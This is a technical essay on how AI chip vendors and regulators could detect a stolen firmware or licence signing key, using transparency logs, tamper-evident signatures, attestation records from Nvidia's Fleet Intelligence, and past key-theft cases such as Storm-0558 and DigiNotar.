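The simplest way to make misuse visible is for the vendor to keep a transparency log, which is a public, append-only record of everything it legitimately signs. If the vendor logs every release, a validly signed release missing from the log is evidence of misuse by a thief or by the vendor itself. An entry the vendor did not expect is also evidence of misuse. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which lets website owners look for certificates they never requested, like those intruders obtained from the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011.

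Sigsum, a logging system for signed files, records only a signed hash of each file, so the log need not reveal the contents. Its designers considered coercion as well as theft, since the log also records anything the signer is forced to sign. Detecting coercion might be more useful than detecting theft to a Chinese buyer worried about a secret American update to its chips.

Outsiders need to know that nobody has quietly edited the log. Most logs use a Merkle tree, which a poster by Sigsum's Niels Möller illustrates with four entries. The log hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get e, c and d together to get f, and e and f together to get the root. Changing any entry changes the root, which the log operator signs.

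To prove that the second entry is in the log, the operator supplies only a and f, which form an inclusion proof. The checker hashes the entry to get b, combines b with a to get e, combines e with f, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof grows very slowly with the size of the log. For about a million entries, it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. A consistency proof uses similar steps to show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

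A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people. Observers can catch this by comparing the signed roots they received. *VCT* (2026), which adapts the idea to records of chatbot conversations, describes incompatible histories as the typical sign of a malicious fork. Sigsum's threat model assumes an attacker who already has the signer's secret key, so the log has to remain useful after the theft.

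Microsoft already offers a commercial service, Signing Transparency, that logs firmware updates as well as applications and gives the submitter a receipt containing the inclusion proof.

A log does not stop a thief from using a key, as Möller points out, though the risk of detection may deter some thieves. In the timing model, logging reduces stealth, so it might discourage routine forgeries but leave a thief willing to use the key in a crisis.

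### The forty-first release

Suppose a vendor numbers and logs its firmware releases and has signed 40 so far. A thief copies the signing key on 1 March and signs a malicious release on 10 March, numbering it 41. The vendor, unaware, signs its own release 41 on 1 June.

The vendor's signing module also counts the signatures it makes. If the thief signed the forgery with a copy of the key, the module's counter would still read 40, matching the 40 releases on the vendor's approved list, and an auditor who compared the two would find nothing wrong. The counter would reveal the forgery only if the thief had signed it with the module itself.

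| How the thief makes and uses release 41 | Who could notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Signs it with the vendor's own module | The vendor's auditor, who finds 41 signatures and 40 approvals | The next audit |
| Signs it with a copied key and logs it | The vendor, if it watches the log | 10 March |
| | Anyone else who watches the log | 1 June, when a second release 41 appears |
| Signs it with a copied key, does not log it, and sends it to a customer | The customer, if it checks the log before installing | 10 March |
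| | The customer, if it compares release numbers | 1 June, when the genuine release 41 arrives |
| Signs it with a copied key and installs it only on the thief's own chips | Nobody | Never, unless the file or a chip gets out |

The numbering makes the June discoveries possible. Milner and colleagues observe that Certificate Transparency has no standard way for two valid entries to contradict each other, so they propose that each certificate carry either a serial number or a hash of the previous certificate. They also note that a clash may be innocent, because the signer's system may have lost track of what it had issued. For example, a vendor that restored its signing server from an old backup could issue two releases numbered 41. An automatic alarm would therefore be safe only if the vendor protected the count as carefully as the key.

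A thief who controls a customer's downloads could defeat a plain serial number by blocking the genuine release 41, delivering a forged one in its place, and letting the genuine release 42 through. The customer would see no gap or duplicate in the numbers. Milner and colleagues describe the same attack on two people who count their messages, in which the attacker makes their counts match again even though the messages differ.

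Including a hash of the previous release in each new one solves this problem. The genuine release 42 then contains the hash of the genuine release 41, which does not match the forgery on the customer's machines. The thief would have to intercept every later release as well, because the customer would discover the forgery as soon as a genuine release arrived.

### Keys that change with use

A signer can build the history into the key instead of relying on a list of releases. In a key-evolving scheme, the private key changes over time while the public key stays the same, which is convenient when the public key is fused into a chip.

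The older schemes of this kind, called forward-secure schemes, protect signatures made before a theft. *SiBIR* (Itkis and Reyzin, 2002) explains that they divide time into periods, such as days, and that the signer replaces the private key at the end of each one. A thief who copies today's key cannot use it to forge signatures from earlier days. This would help a verifier that discovered a theft late and needed to know which older reports it could still trust. But the thief can calculate every future key in the same way as the owner, so the verifier cannot tell the two apart from then on.

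In *Cryptographic tamper evidence*, Itkis (2003) found a way to make the thief's keys diverge from the vendor's. As Franklin (2006) explains in *A survey of key evolving cryptosystems*, each new key depends on real randomness, so the thief cannot predict it. In a simplified version, the vendor draws a fresh random number before each signature, and every signature carries a trace of all the numbers drawn so far. A thief who copies everything after release 40 has the same history as the vendor up to that point. For release 41, the vendor and the thief draw different numbers, and their histories never agree again.

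Itkis's test, called Div, takes two signatures and determines whether a forger made one of them. It works even against an attacker who chooses every message the owner signs, sees every signature and can copy all the secrets at any time. Itkis accepts that it may be impossible to tell which signature is the forgery. A regulator would learn that someone else had the key, but might not know which firmware to remove.

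The test also depends on the owner continuing to sign after the theft. If a vendor signs four releases a year, a theft could go undetected for up to three months, even if an observer already had the forged file. The vendor could shorten this delay by signing a brief, dated statement every day, but using a root key more often exposes it to more people and equipment.

Milner and colleagues apply a similar idea to the Common Access Card, the identity card of US defence personnel. Each time the card opens a door, it commits to a new secret that it must prove it holds next time. If someone clones the card, whichever of the two cards is used first makes the other's secret out of date, so the system detects the cloning when the other card is used. Milner and colleagues verified this with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. A licensing system could use the same method to detect copies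 of an individual chip's keys, but only for chips that contact the regulator.

### Hidden marks

A vendor that wants to identify the forgery, not just prove that one exists, needs a mark that the thief cannot reproduce. Błaśkiewicz, Kutyłowski and Słowik (2021), in *Signature-in-signature*, hide a second signature inside the first. Their example uses Schnorr signatures, in which the signer has a private key, x, and picks a fresh random number, k, for each message. The signature consists of two numbers:

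e = Hash(message, g<sup>k</sup>)  
s = k − ex (mod q)

Here g and q are public constants. Anyone who knows x can recover k by rearranging the second equation to k = s + ex (mod q). Normally k is a random number, but in this scheme it is an encoded second signature on the same message, made with another private key. The outer signature passes the standard check, and nobody who looks at it can tell that it contains anything unusual.

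If the outer key leaks, the owner publishes the public key for the inner signatures. An examiner then recovers k from each disputed signature and checks it for a valid inner signature. The thief's forgeries contain none, even if the thief has extracted k from many genuine releases, because the inner signatures don't help the thief make new ones without the hidden public key.

This is more useful for convincing other people than for informing the vendor, which could check its own list of releases. It would be especially useful after a public leak, when chip owners need to tell genuine old firmware from new forgeries and may not trust the vendor's list.

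The scheme works only if the owner adopts it before the theft and the thief does not obtain the inner private key. Błaśkiewicz and colleagues' design keeps both private keys in the same device, so someone who extracts everything can forge both signatures. The scheme works better against someone who calculates the outer key from its public half. The inner key also has to be shorter, for instance 256 bits inside a 512-bit scheme. Everyone must therefore register the disputed signatures, or their hashes, before the owner reveals the inner public key, which the thief could then attack. Błaśkiewicz and colleagues call their scheme a draft. A vendor acting in bad faith could also leave the hidden mark out of a backdoored release and later disown that release.

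Funkspiel schemes hide an alarm. The name is German for "radio game", the wartime practice of forcing captured agents to keep transmitting. *Funkspiel Schemes* (Håstad, Jonsson and colleagues, 2000) tells the story of Lauwers, an Allied radio operator whom German intelligence captured in the Netherlands in 1942. Lauwers's security check was to corrupt every sixteenth letter. In two of the three old messages the Germans had, the corrupted letter happened to be the "o" in "stop", so Lauwers told them the check was to misspell "stop". The explanation fitted their evidence, and the messages they made Lauwers send carried the wrong check.

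In the electronic version, a bank card adds a code to each transaction, calculated from a secret it shares with the bank. If the card senses a break-in, it replaces the secret with a random value and otherwise works normally. The thief's next withdrawal then carries a bad code, so the bank can photograph whoever is at the machine. After each use, the card passes the secret through a one-way function, which cannot be run backwards, so the thief cannot check the stolen value against old transactions. In another version, each forged code has a one in two chance of passing, so ten in a row would pass about once in 1,024 attempts.

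A vendor could not protect a root key by replacing it with a fake, because the thief would test it against the public key. The vendor would have to put the alarm in a separate code attached to each release. If the vendor had a backup, though, it would still be better for a signing module that sensed a break-in to erase the root key than to let a thief leave with a working copy. An alarm code seems better suited to the chips. A chip that sensed drilling could keep requesting licences with a bad code, so the regulator would know that somebody had opened it. But this would reveal only an attack on that chip, and no sensor would detect an employee copying a backup of the root key.

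Lauwers's alarm failed for a different reason. London was used to poor telegraphy from its agents and took the wrong check for a mistake.

### Detecting use is not detecting copying

A funkspiel device comes closest to detecting the theft itself because its sensor responds to the break-in, but the warning reaches the owner only when the thief uses the device. The other designs detect only a signature that an honest party sees, not the copying of the key.

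If a state copies a firmware signing key and uses it only on chips in its own sealed data centre, the vendor's records, the public log and every other customer's machines are exactly as they would have been without the theft. Milner and colleagues' result implies that no protocol among those parties can soundly detect the theft. Better cryptography cannot remove this limit, but a defector or an inspector inside the data centre could provide the evidence those parties lack.

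Designers can make it harder to use a stolen key secretly. A chip could refuse any firmware or licence without an inclusion proof from a public log. The chip would not need a network connection, because the 640-byte proof could come with the file. The thief would then have to enter each forgery in the log, where the vendor could see it, or steal the log's signing key as well. If the chip also required signatures from several independent witnesses to the log, a thief who wanted to avoid logging forgeries would have to steal more keys.

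A thief who obtained all of them could create a private version of the log and show it only to the isolated chips, which could not compare it with the public one. The added requirement would make the operation harder and a mistake more likely, but the same limit would apply if the thief succeeded.

### What existing chips can support

Vendors could start logging and numbering releases for chips they have already sold, since this changes only the signing facility's procedures. They would need to log the old releases too, or genuine older firmware would look forged. Sigsum's documentation argues that logging is an improvement even if users' devices do not enforce it. Verifiers could also take the firmware hash from a chip's attestation report and look it up in the log, much as they compare it with a reference manifest.

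Making the chip itself reject unlogged firmware is harder, because the read-only code on existing chips checks only a signature. An update could add a log check at a later stage, but a thief with the firmware signing key could replace that stage. The update would be more useful against a thief who had only the licence key and so could not sign firmware to remove the check, though the chip's owner would still have to install it.

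| Design | On chips already sold | With new silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency log with numbered releases | Owners and verifiers can check the log | The chip can refuse unlogged firmware |
| Tamper-evident signatures | The vendor can attach them beside the ordinary signature for people to compare | The chip can require them |
| Signature-in-signature | Works if the chip accepts a suitable signature type that includes a random number | Chips can be built to accept a suitable type |
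| Funkspiel alarm | Needs a tamper sensor and continuous power | The designer can include both |

Signature-in-signature is the easiest to hide and possibly the easiest to deploy, because the chip performs its usual check. Chips that accept only the older standard form of RSA signature cannot use it, because that form contains no random number.

Funkspiel alarms require the most from the hardware. Håstad and colleagues note that ordinary smartcards have no internal power supply and so cannot react to a break-in while disconnected, unlike larger secure modules such as the IBM 4758. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more suitable AI chip, with a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate processor that enforces rules, although early versions may have to compromise on security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says many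 AI chips can already perform operations such as signing, but their resistance to attackers is uncertain, so even these operations may require new chips. It estimates that secure on-chip cryptography would take one to three years.

Inspectors who have some access to a data centre may also want to know whether its chips kept running approved firmware between visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to check, including a hardware counter that detects when someone swaps the firmware, attestation requests sent at random times, and electricity meters outside the chip. The meters would work with existing chips and do not rely on the root key, but the owner has to let someone install them.

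## What firmware and attestation records could reveal on deployed AI chips

Fleet Intelligence, the Nvidia tracking software that some foreign cloud companies will have to use, is the largest system now collecting firmware records from AI chips. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional dashboard for spotting overheating, wasted power and failing parts, and did not design it to catch key thieves. But it also gathers signed evidence about each chip's firmware, which might contain traces of a stolen root key being used.

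### From the chip to a pass or fail

The owner installs a software agent on each server. As Nvidia describes the process, the agent requests measurements of each chip's running firmware, and the chip signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to an Nvidia root. The agent sends the signed report to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. The service compares the measurements with reference manifests, which Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand.

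Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the conditions a chip must meet to pass attestation. The chip's certificates must lead back to Nvidia and must not be expired or revoked. The report must have a valid signature and contain the random number sent with the request, so that the owner cannot resend an old report. The measurements must match the manifests for the firmware and driver versions that the chip reports. The result also includes an identifier for the chip and shows whether secure boot and debugging features are on.

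The agent separately sends readings such as temperature, power draw and workload. The chip's signature covers the firmware measurements, but the agent collects these readings on a server the owner controls, so a dishonest owner could probably falsify those readings without stealing any key.

Old records matter because someone may discover a theft years late. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives the dashboard's default retention period as 365 days, which the customer can change. The verifier keeps its own records of each chip's identity, certificates and internet address, but Nvidia says it deletes these once it no longer needs them to run, secure or debug the service. If a silent theft lasted 900 days, as in the earlier chip-day example, the dashboard would by default no longer have records from the first 535 days.

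### Which chips report

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the company will require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported on 6 November that cloud providers in Southeast Asia already had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners.

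The 100,000 chips covered must be a small part of the total in use, since Nvidia's own cloud service runs on hundreds of thousands. Attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H20, can send temperatures and error messages through Fleet Intelligence but not signed firmware reports. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not announced a start date, a list of covered models or a penalty for operators that refuse.

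Honest owners are also more likely to enrol. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a server company with a Malaysian hub who would gladly install the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy chips. Smugglers and states running forged firmware in their own sealed data centres have no such incentive, so their chips would produce no records.

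### Eight signals

At least eight kinds of evidence could indicate that a root key has been stolen. Fleet Intelligence collects some of this evidence, and the rest would have to come from the vendor's files, electricity meter readings or site visits.

| Signal | Key it would implicate | Innocent fault that looks the same | After a silent theft | After a public leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validly signed firmware missing from the manifest | Firmware signing | Missing manifest, developer mode | Only if the firmware reaches a chip that reports | Yes, probably on many chips |
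| Impossible version history | Firmware signing | Display bug, swapped part | Only on chips that report | Yes, where attackers are careless |
| One device identity in two places | Attestation certificates, or just that chip's own key | Moved server, new internet address, duplicate serial numbers | Only if the thief copies a real chip's identity | Yes, until verifiers reject the old certificates |
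| More certificates or licences than the owner issued | Attestation certificates or licence signing | Lost or late records | Certificates, if the thief sends them to a verifier; licences, rarely | Yes, licences for as long as chips accept them |
| Network delay that contradicts the stated location | Attestation certificates, but only weakly | Congestion, indirect routing, wrong address on file | Rarely, because a stand-in can answer from the right place | Sometimes, from careless users |
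| Power use that contradicts reported work | Licence or firmware signing | Cooling, other equipment, faulty meter | Yes, if there is an independent meter | Yes, on the same condition |
| Unexplained entries in signing-facility logs | Whichever key the facility holds | Test signature, restored backup | Only if the thief touched logged equipment | The same, but investigators know to look |
| Physical inspection finds the wrong chips or firmware | Depends on what inspectors find | Repairs, clerical errors | Yes, if inspectors reach the right chips | Yes |

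### Firmware that nobody released

The most direct sign of a stolen firmware key would be validly signed firmware that is missing from the manifest. However, an attestation report gives the verifier only hashes of the firmware. A hash that doesn't match the manifest shows that the chip is running unapproved firmware, but not whether that firmware is validly signed. An attacker could cause the same mismatch without a key by exploiting a bug in secure boot. To distinguish a stolen key from a secure boot bug, investigators need a copy of the firmware so that they can check its signature and look for the release in the vendor's records or a transparency log.

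Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* attributes mismatches to developer mode or unsupported versions, and it has a separate error code for a manifest that the service cannot find. If a mismatch persists in normal operation with supported versions, the guide advises the customer to stop using the machine and find one that passes. This is sensible for someone who needs a trustworthy server today but unhelpful for an investigation. A vendor worried about its root key should ask for the rejected machine, because it may contain the only available copy of the thief's firmware.

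Version histories could expose a forgery even if each report looks normal on its own. A chip should not report a release before the vendor has built it, or return to an old release that its anti-rollback counter forbids. Milner and colleagues look for contradictions like these. However, dashboard errors can also produce them. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, version 1.6 fixed a bug that displayed the wrong agent version after an upgrade, and version 1.4 corrected how one analysis tool read a chip's firmware version. The signed reports behind the dashboard could settle such cases if someone had kept them.

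Another weakness is that a measurement describes only the firmware running at the moment of the check. An owner who knew when the daily check was due could run altered firmware and restart with approved firmware just before the check. More frequent checks at unpredictable times would make this harder. If the altered firmware ran half the time and the owner could not restart before answering, the chance that seven random checks would all miss it would be 1 in 128. Continuous attestation would leave no such gaps, but it would need hardware that records every firmware change, and the record would be only as reliable as the code that wrote it.

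### Identities that do not add up

Because the verifier records internet addresses alongside chip identities, Nvidia could notice one chip reporting from both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen on the same day. This can have innocent explanations, such as a data centre that routes its traffic through another country. Serial numbers can also repeat by mistake, and version 1.3 of Fleet Intelligence fixed a bug that reported duplicates for Nvidia's GB200 chips.

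If the duplication is real, investigators can narrow down its cause by comparing the long-term identity keys that the vendor certified at the factory, rather than keys derived from firmware, which change with legitimate updates. If both places use the same identity key, someone has extracted it from one chip or is forwarding requests to that chip, and the root key may be safe. Two different keys with valid certificates for the same chip are much more worrying, because either the factory made an error or someone other than the vendor has the attestation certificate key.

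A careful thief would avoid duplicates by forging certificates for chips that don't exist, so the vendor would have to check certificates against its record of genuine device keys. Nvidia's verifier has an error code for a certificate whose revocation status is "unknown". A forged certificate might trigger this error if the revocation service uses a list of every certificate Nvidia issued, but it would pass if the service checks only for revoked certificates. A genuine certificate could also show up as unknown if the factory's records reached the service late.

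Counting licences would be harder, because a thief would send a forged one straight to the chip. With an off-switch like Petrie's, the regulator might learn only that a chip was still running after its last genuine licence should have expired. That would be strong evidence that the licence key had been compromised, provided the regulator could establish that the chip was running and that nobody had tampered with it.

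### Delay and distance

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for about 100 kilometres between the two ends. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reports that Fleet Intelligence uses the delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers to estimate the chip's location about as accurately as its internet address would. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that methods of this kind are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell most countries apart, but not neighbouring data centres.

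A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has moved, because congestion and indirect routing also add delay, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes. A reply that arrives too quickly for the chip's claimed location is much stronger evidence, since no signal can travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses each server's fastest measured reply to draw a circle that must contain the chip, so a claimed location outside any of these circles is false.

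Suppose an owner has registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres from Hong Kong, and a server in Hong Kong receives a reply signed with the chip's key 5 milliseconds after sending a request. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could travel only 750 kilometres each way in that time, so whatever signed the reply is within 750 kilometres of the server. Unless the records are wrong about where the server or the chip is supposed to be, the owner has moved the chip or someone else is using its identity.

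Neither explanation requires a stolen root key, and a root key thief would probably pass the test. The thief could ship the real chips elsewhere and leave an ordinary computer in the approved data centre with forged certificates for the missing chips. The computer would reply from the right place at the right speed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends stronger physical protection for each chip's identity key, which would stop people extracting it but not stop this thief from certifying new keys.

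In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to identify a chip without relying on keys. Their program makes parts of a chip race to update a shared counter and uses the order in which they succeed as a fingerprint, which works because no two chips are identical. A verifier would record fingerprints before sale, then send a new random seed with each check so that the owner could not replay an old answer. On 24 Nvidia H200 chips, matching a single run to the closest recorded fingerprint identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%.

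This fingerprinting could expose a stand-in that had valid certificates, but the current version is better at identifying a chip than locating it. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1%, the 29 milliseconds of uncertainty would correspond to about 2,900 kilometres of fibre. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable as chips age, heat up and are moved, or that nobody can simulate a chip fast enough to fake its fingerprint.

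### Meters, facility logs and visits

A data centre's power use is hard to hide, but its owner can easily offer innocent explanations for it. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that draw 700 watts each, and the owner reports that 2,000 of them have stopped because their licences expired. An independent meter should show a drop of about 1.4 megawatts. If it does not, those chips may be running on forged licences, or the owner may have used the electricity for other machines. Hot weather could also raise the cooling load enough to hide part of the drop.

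*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a fuller version, in which inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on trusted computers and check that the total declared work accounts for the power used. The paper says the method still has unsolved technical problems. If it worked, it would reveal undeclared work whichever key the thief had used, if any, so it would be better at detecting the violation than at showing that a key had been stolen.

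The signing facility is the only place where the copying itself might leave a trace. Door records, camera footage and the inventory of encrypted backups could show that someone had access without a good reason. But harmless entries can also look suspicious, such as when engineers sign a test file and forget to record why. Because a copied key bypasses the signing module, logs kept by the people who receive forgeries may be more useful. In 2023, for example, a customer's logs revealed that the hacking group Storm-0558 was using a stolen Microsoft signing key.

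After a public leak, the owner knows the key is out, but facility records might still show when it was copied. If investigators can date the copying to March, verifiers can go on trusting reports from February.

Inspectors can examine hardware that sends no reports, if they know where it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspection as highly effective but recommends saving it for high-risk cases because it is expensive. Inspections can also fail. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro helped stage non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

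A stolen attestation certificate key would make that trick much more convincing, because the missing servers could keep sending clean reports. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works. Inspectors could also switch off a randomly chosen rack and check whether its chips still answer fresh attestation requests. If they do, either somebody mislabelled the rack or another machine is answering for them.

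Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls, but it would work well for investigating a suspected key theft. A laboratory could read the returned chip's firmware and check its signature, which a remote verifier cannot do.

### When the report itself is false

In May 2026, researchers reported that, without a stolen root key, they could forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version on one generation of AMD server processors. A chip may therefore be compromised even if its report is clean, and a false report does not prove that somebody has stolen the root key.

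Nvidia's chips may have similar weaknesses. Tee and Happel point out that the chips hold their attestation keys in security features that Nvidia did not design to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access. Someone with the right laboratory equipment might extract a chip's key and impersonate that chip.

A thief could also steal other keys. Nvidia signs its reference manifests, so someone with the manifest key could add malicious firmware to the approved list. That might fool a customer who runs the verifier locally and loads manifests from a file, though the remote service fetches its manifests from Nvidia. The remote service also signs its results so other software can rely on them, and someone who stole that signing key could issue passing results without involving a chip.

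When investigators find false reports, the range of affected chips can help them identify the cause. False reports from one chip suggest that someone extracted its key. If they come from many chips of one generation, a flaw in that generation is more likely. If the reports span several unrelated generations, or have valid certificates for chips the factory never made, the most likely cause is a compromised attestation certificate key.

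If the thief's firmware controls its own measurements, the chip will pass attestation every day, and investigators may never detect a false report. Repeated passes would then add no assurance beyond the first.

### One false alarm a day

Suppose Fleet Intelligence checks 100,000 chips once a day and gives a false alarm in one of every 100,000 checks. That is about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If a careful thief leaves four traces a year and the system catches all of them, only 4 of the year's 369 alarms, about 1%, are real. After 90 false alarms caused by faulty drivers and missing files, an investigator will find it hard to take the next alarm seriously.

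A false alarm rate of one in 100,000 is also optimistic. Checks fail for reasons unrelated to the chip, including time-outs and an unreachable revocation service. Intel, whose attestation service forwards evidence to Nvidia's verifier, warns that the random number in a request may expire before the check finishes if the verifier is slow. One false alarm per 1,000 checks would mean 100 a day, and the thief's four traces would be mixed in with about 36,500 false alarms a year.

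Repeating a failed check removes many false alarms. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes checking chip locations over mobile networks, considers a chip that erases its own key if it replies too slowly. Even if the time limit is long enough for 99.9% of honest replies, erasing the key after one failure would disable about 100 honest chips a day in a fleet of 100,000. *5G CATS* therefore bases the decision on a series of replies. Requiring three failures in a row would reduce the false alarms to about one every 27 years if failures were independent, but they are not, because a congested network tends to stay congested.

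Repeating a failed check does not help when the cause is a missing manifest, because the check will fail every time until someone uploads the manifest. A thief who briefly ran forged firmware and then restored the approved version would pass the second check. If the vendor then dismissed the first failure as a glitch, it would discard the evidence of the forgery.

Combining signals works better when they have different innocent causes. A bad update can produce both a manifest mismatch and a strange version history, so seeing both adds little. A hardware fingerprint is less likely to fail for the same reason as a certificate check. At Tee and Happel's single-run error rate, fingerprinting all 100,000 chips every day would wrongly flag about 1,200 a day. If Nvidia fingerprinted only the chip behind each daily false alarm, the test would wrongly back up about four of those alarms a year. Avellar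 and Grunewald recommend the same order for location checks, with cheap remote tests first, then video, then on-site inspections for cases that are still suspicious.

The vendor can also sort alarms by what the chips reported. Some versions of Nvidia's verifier list the measurements that failed to match. Random corruption should give a different wrong hash each time, while a thief's firmware gives the same one on every chip that runs it. Test builds and old releases also give repeated hashes, but the vendor can recognise those from its own records. If two unrelated customers report the same hash and it matches nothing the vendor has ever built, the pair deserves far more attention than two ordinary alarms. To compare hashes this way, Nvidia would have to keep failed reports for years, even when the chip passed on the second try.

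After a public leak, the same alarms become much easier to interpret. If attackers used the published key to install malicious firmware on 1,000 enrolled chips, and that firmware did not control its own measurements, there would be 1,000 real alarms and about one false alarm on the first day. But the vendor would already know that the key had leaked, so the alarms would mainly show which customers needed help.

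## Recorded cases of secret key theft

Spies and criminals have stolen secrets comparable to a chip's root key, and four of those cases are well documented. In 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, which issued website certificates, and RSA, which made login tokens. British and American intelligence agencies collected keys that protect mobile phone calls, according to documents published in 2015. The keys at Microsoft and DigiNotar are the closest to a root key, because each could sign credentials that many computers would accept. The RSA and phone secrets were long lists of keys, each shared between one device and a server.

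### Microsoft's consumer signing key

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the company's identity system issues a token, a short signed message stating who the user is. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the signing key can therefore make a token for any user without knowing the user's password.

In May and June 2023, a group called Storm-0558 broke into email accounts using a stolen key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The main public report on the intrusion is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts. Microsoft identified the group from the servers it used, and several of the board's sources tied it to China. The group got into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce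 secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

Two earlier mistakes made the key more useful to the group. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the process. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but business mail servers accepted it too because Microsoft had started listing its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the code that told them apart.

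The State Department noticed the intrusion first. It paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its security staff used the log to record which applications normally opened the department's mail and how they behaved. They wrote a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when activity departed from this pattern. Staff saw unusual access on 15 June, and the rule raised several alerts the next day. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had given false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

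Microsoft could not tell from the log that anyone had forged a token. It first assumed that the intruder had stolen a password or compromised a device. It took ten days to find that the tokens were signed with the 2016 key and that its own identity system had not issued them. In Milner and colleagues' terms, the tokens were acausal messages, so only Microsoft could recognise them. It did not look until a customer complained about odd behaviour.

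The discovery also involved some luck. Few if any other victims had bought the detailed log, and few organisations that had it studied it closely. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it had been breached, 17 days after the group first got in. It could not review what the group had done in that time, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for customers without the premium licence.

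A thief who attacks more targets is more likely to be noticed. If each of the 22 organisations had a 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice would have been about 68%. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets selectively, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection, which is roughly what Axelrod and Iliev's model recommends. The key could have opened almost any mailbox on the service, but the group used it on a small number of people, some of whom were preparing for the secretary of state's trip to Beijing.

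According to the board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June and had cleared stored login data that depended on it by 27 June. The group then tried to make new tokens with the invalidated key. This helped investigators because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with that key, so every new signature had to come from the group. A chip vendor could also use a revoked key to track a thief's activity, but only if the thief's attempts reached a server that kept records.

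The board could not establish how or when the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key while the company was creating it and that someone calculated it with a quantum computer. In September 2023, Microsoft said publicly that the group had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file of memory contents that a computer saves when it fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

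Storm-0558 had also broken into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, through an engineer's account. Microsoft suspects a connection to the key theft but has no direct evidence of one. When the board finished its review in March 2024, it was still unclear whether the group had taken other keys.

The theft therefore stayed secret for between a month and seven years, or about two years if the group took the key during the 2021 break-in. The date of first use is also uncertain. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so there may have been forgeries before 15 May that nobody can now find.

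### DigiNotar's certificates

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs certificates linking websites to their public keys. Browsers accepted a certificate for any site from any authority they trusted, so a certificate for Google signed by DigiNotar would normally work, even though Google had never asked for one.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the security company Fox-IT's report on the break-in at DigiNotar. The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 fraudulent certificates, including some in the names of Google, Facebook and the CIA.

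DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, but the intruder controlled the servers that sent it signing requests. The intruder could therefore use the keys without copying them.

The intruder left a phrase in Farsi that investigators also found after a break-in four months earlier at Comodo, another certificate authority. The intruder also once connected without the usual proxy, a server that hides the user's address, and corrected the mistake within seconds. The exposed address was in Iran, as were several others that investigators linked to the intrusion. This is good evidence that the intruder was in Iran, but it does not show whether the Iranian government was involved.

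DigiNotar discovered part of the problem itself. Its daily automated test compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records. The test had stopped working, and when it resumed on 19 July, it immediately found a mismatch. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) lists 128 certificates revoked that day, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. DigiNotar also hired a security firm, and by the end of the month its staff thought they had contained the incident.

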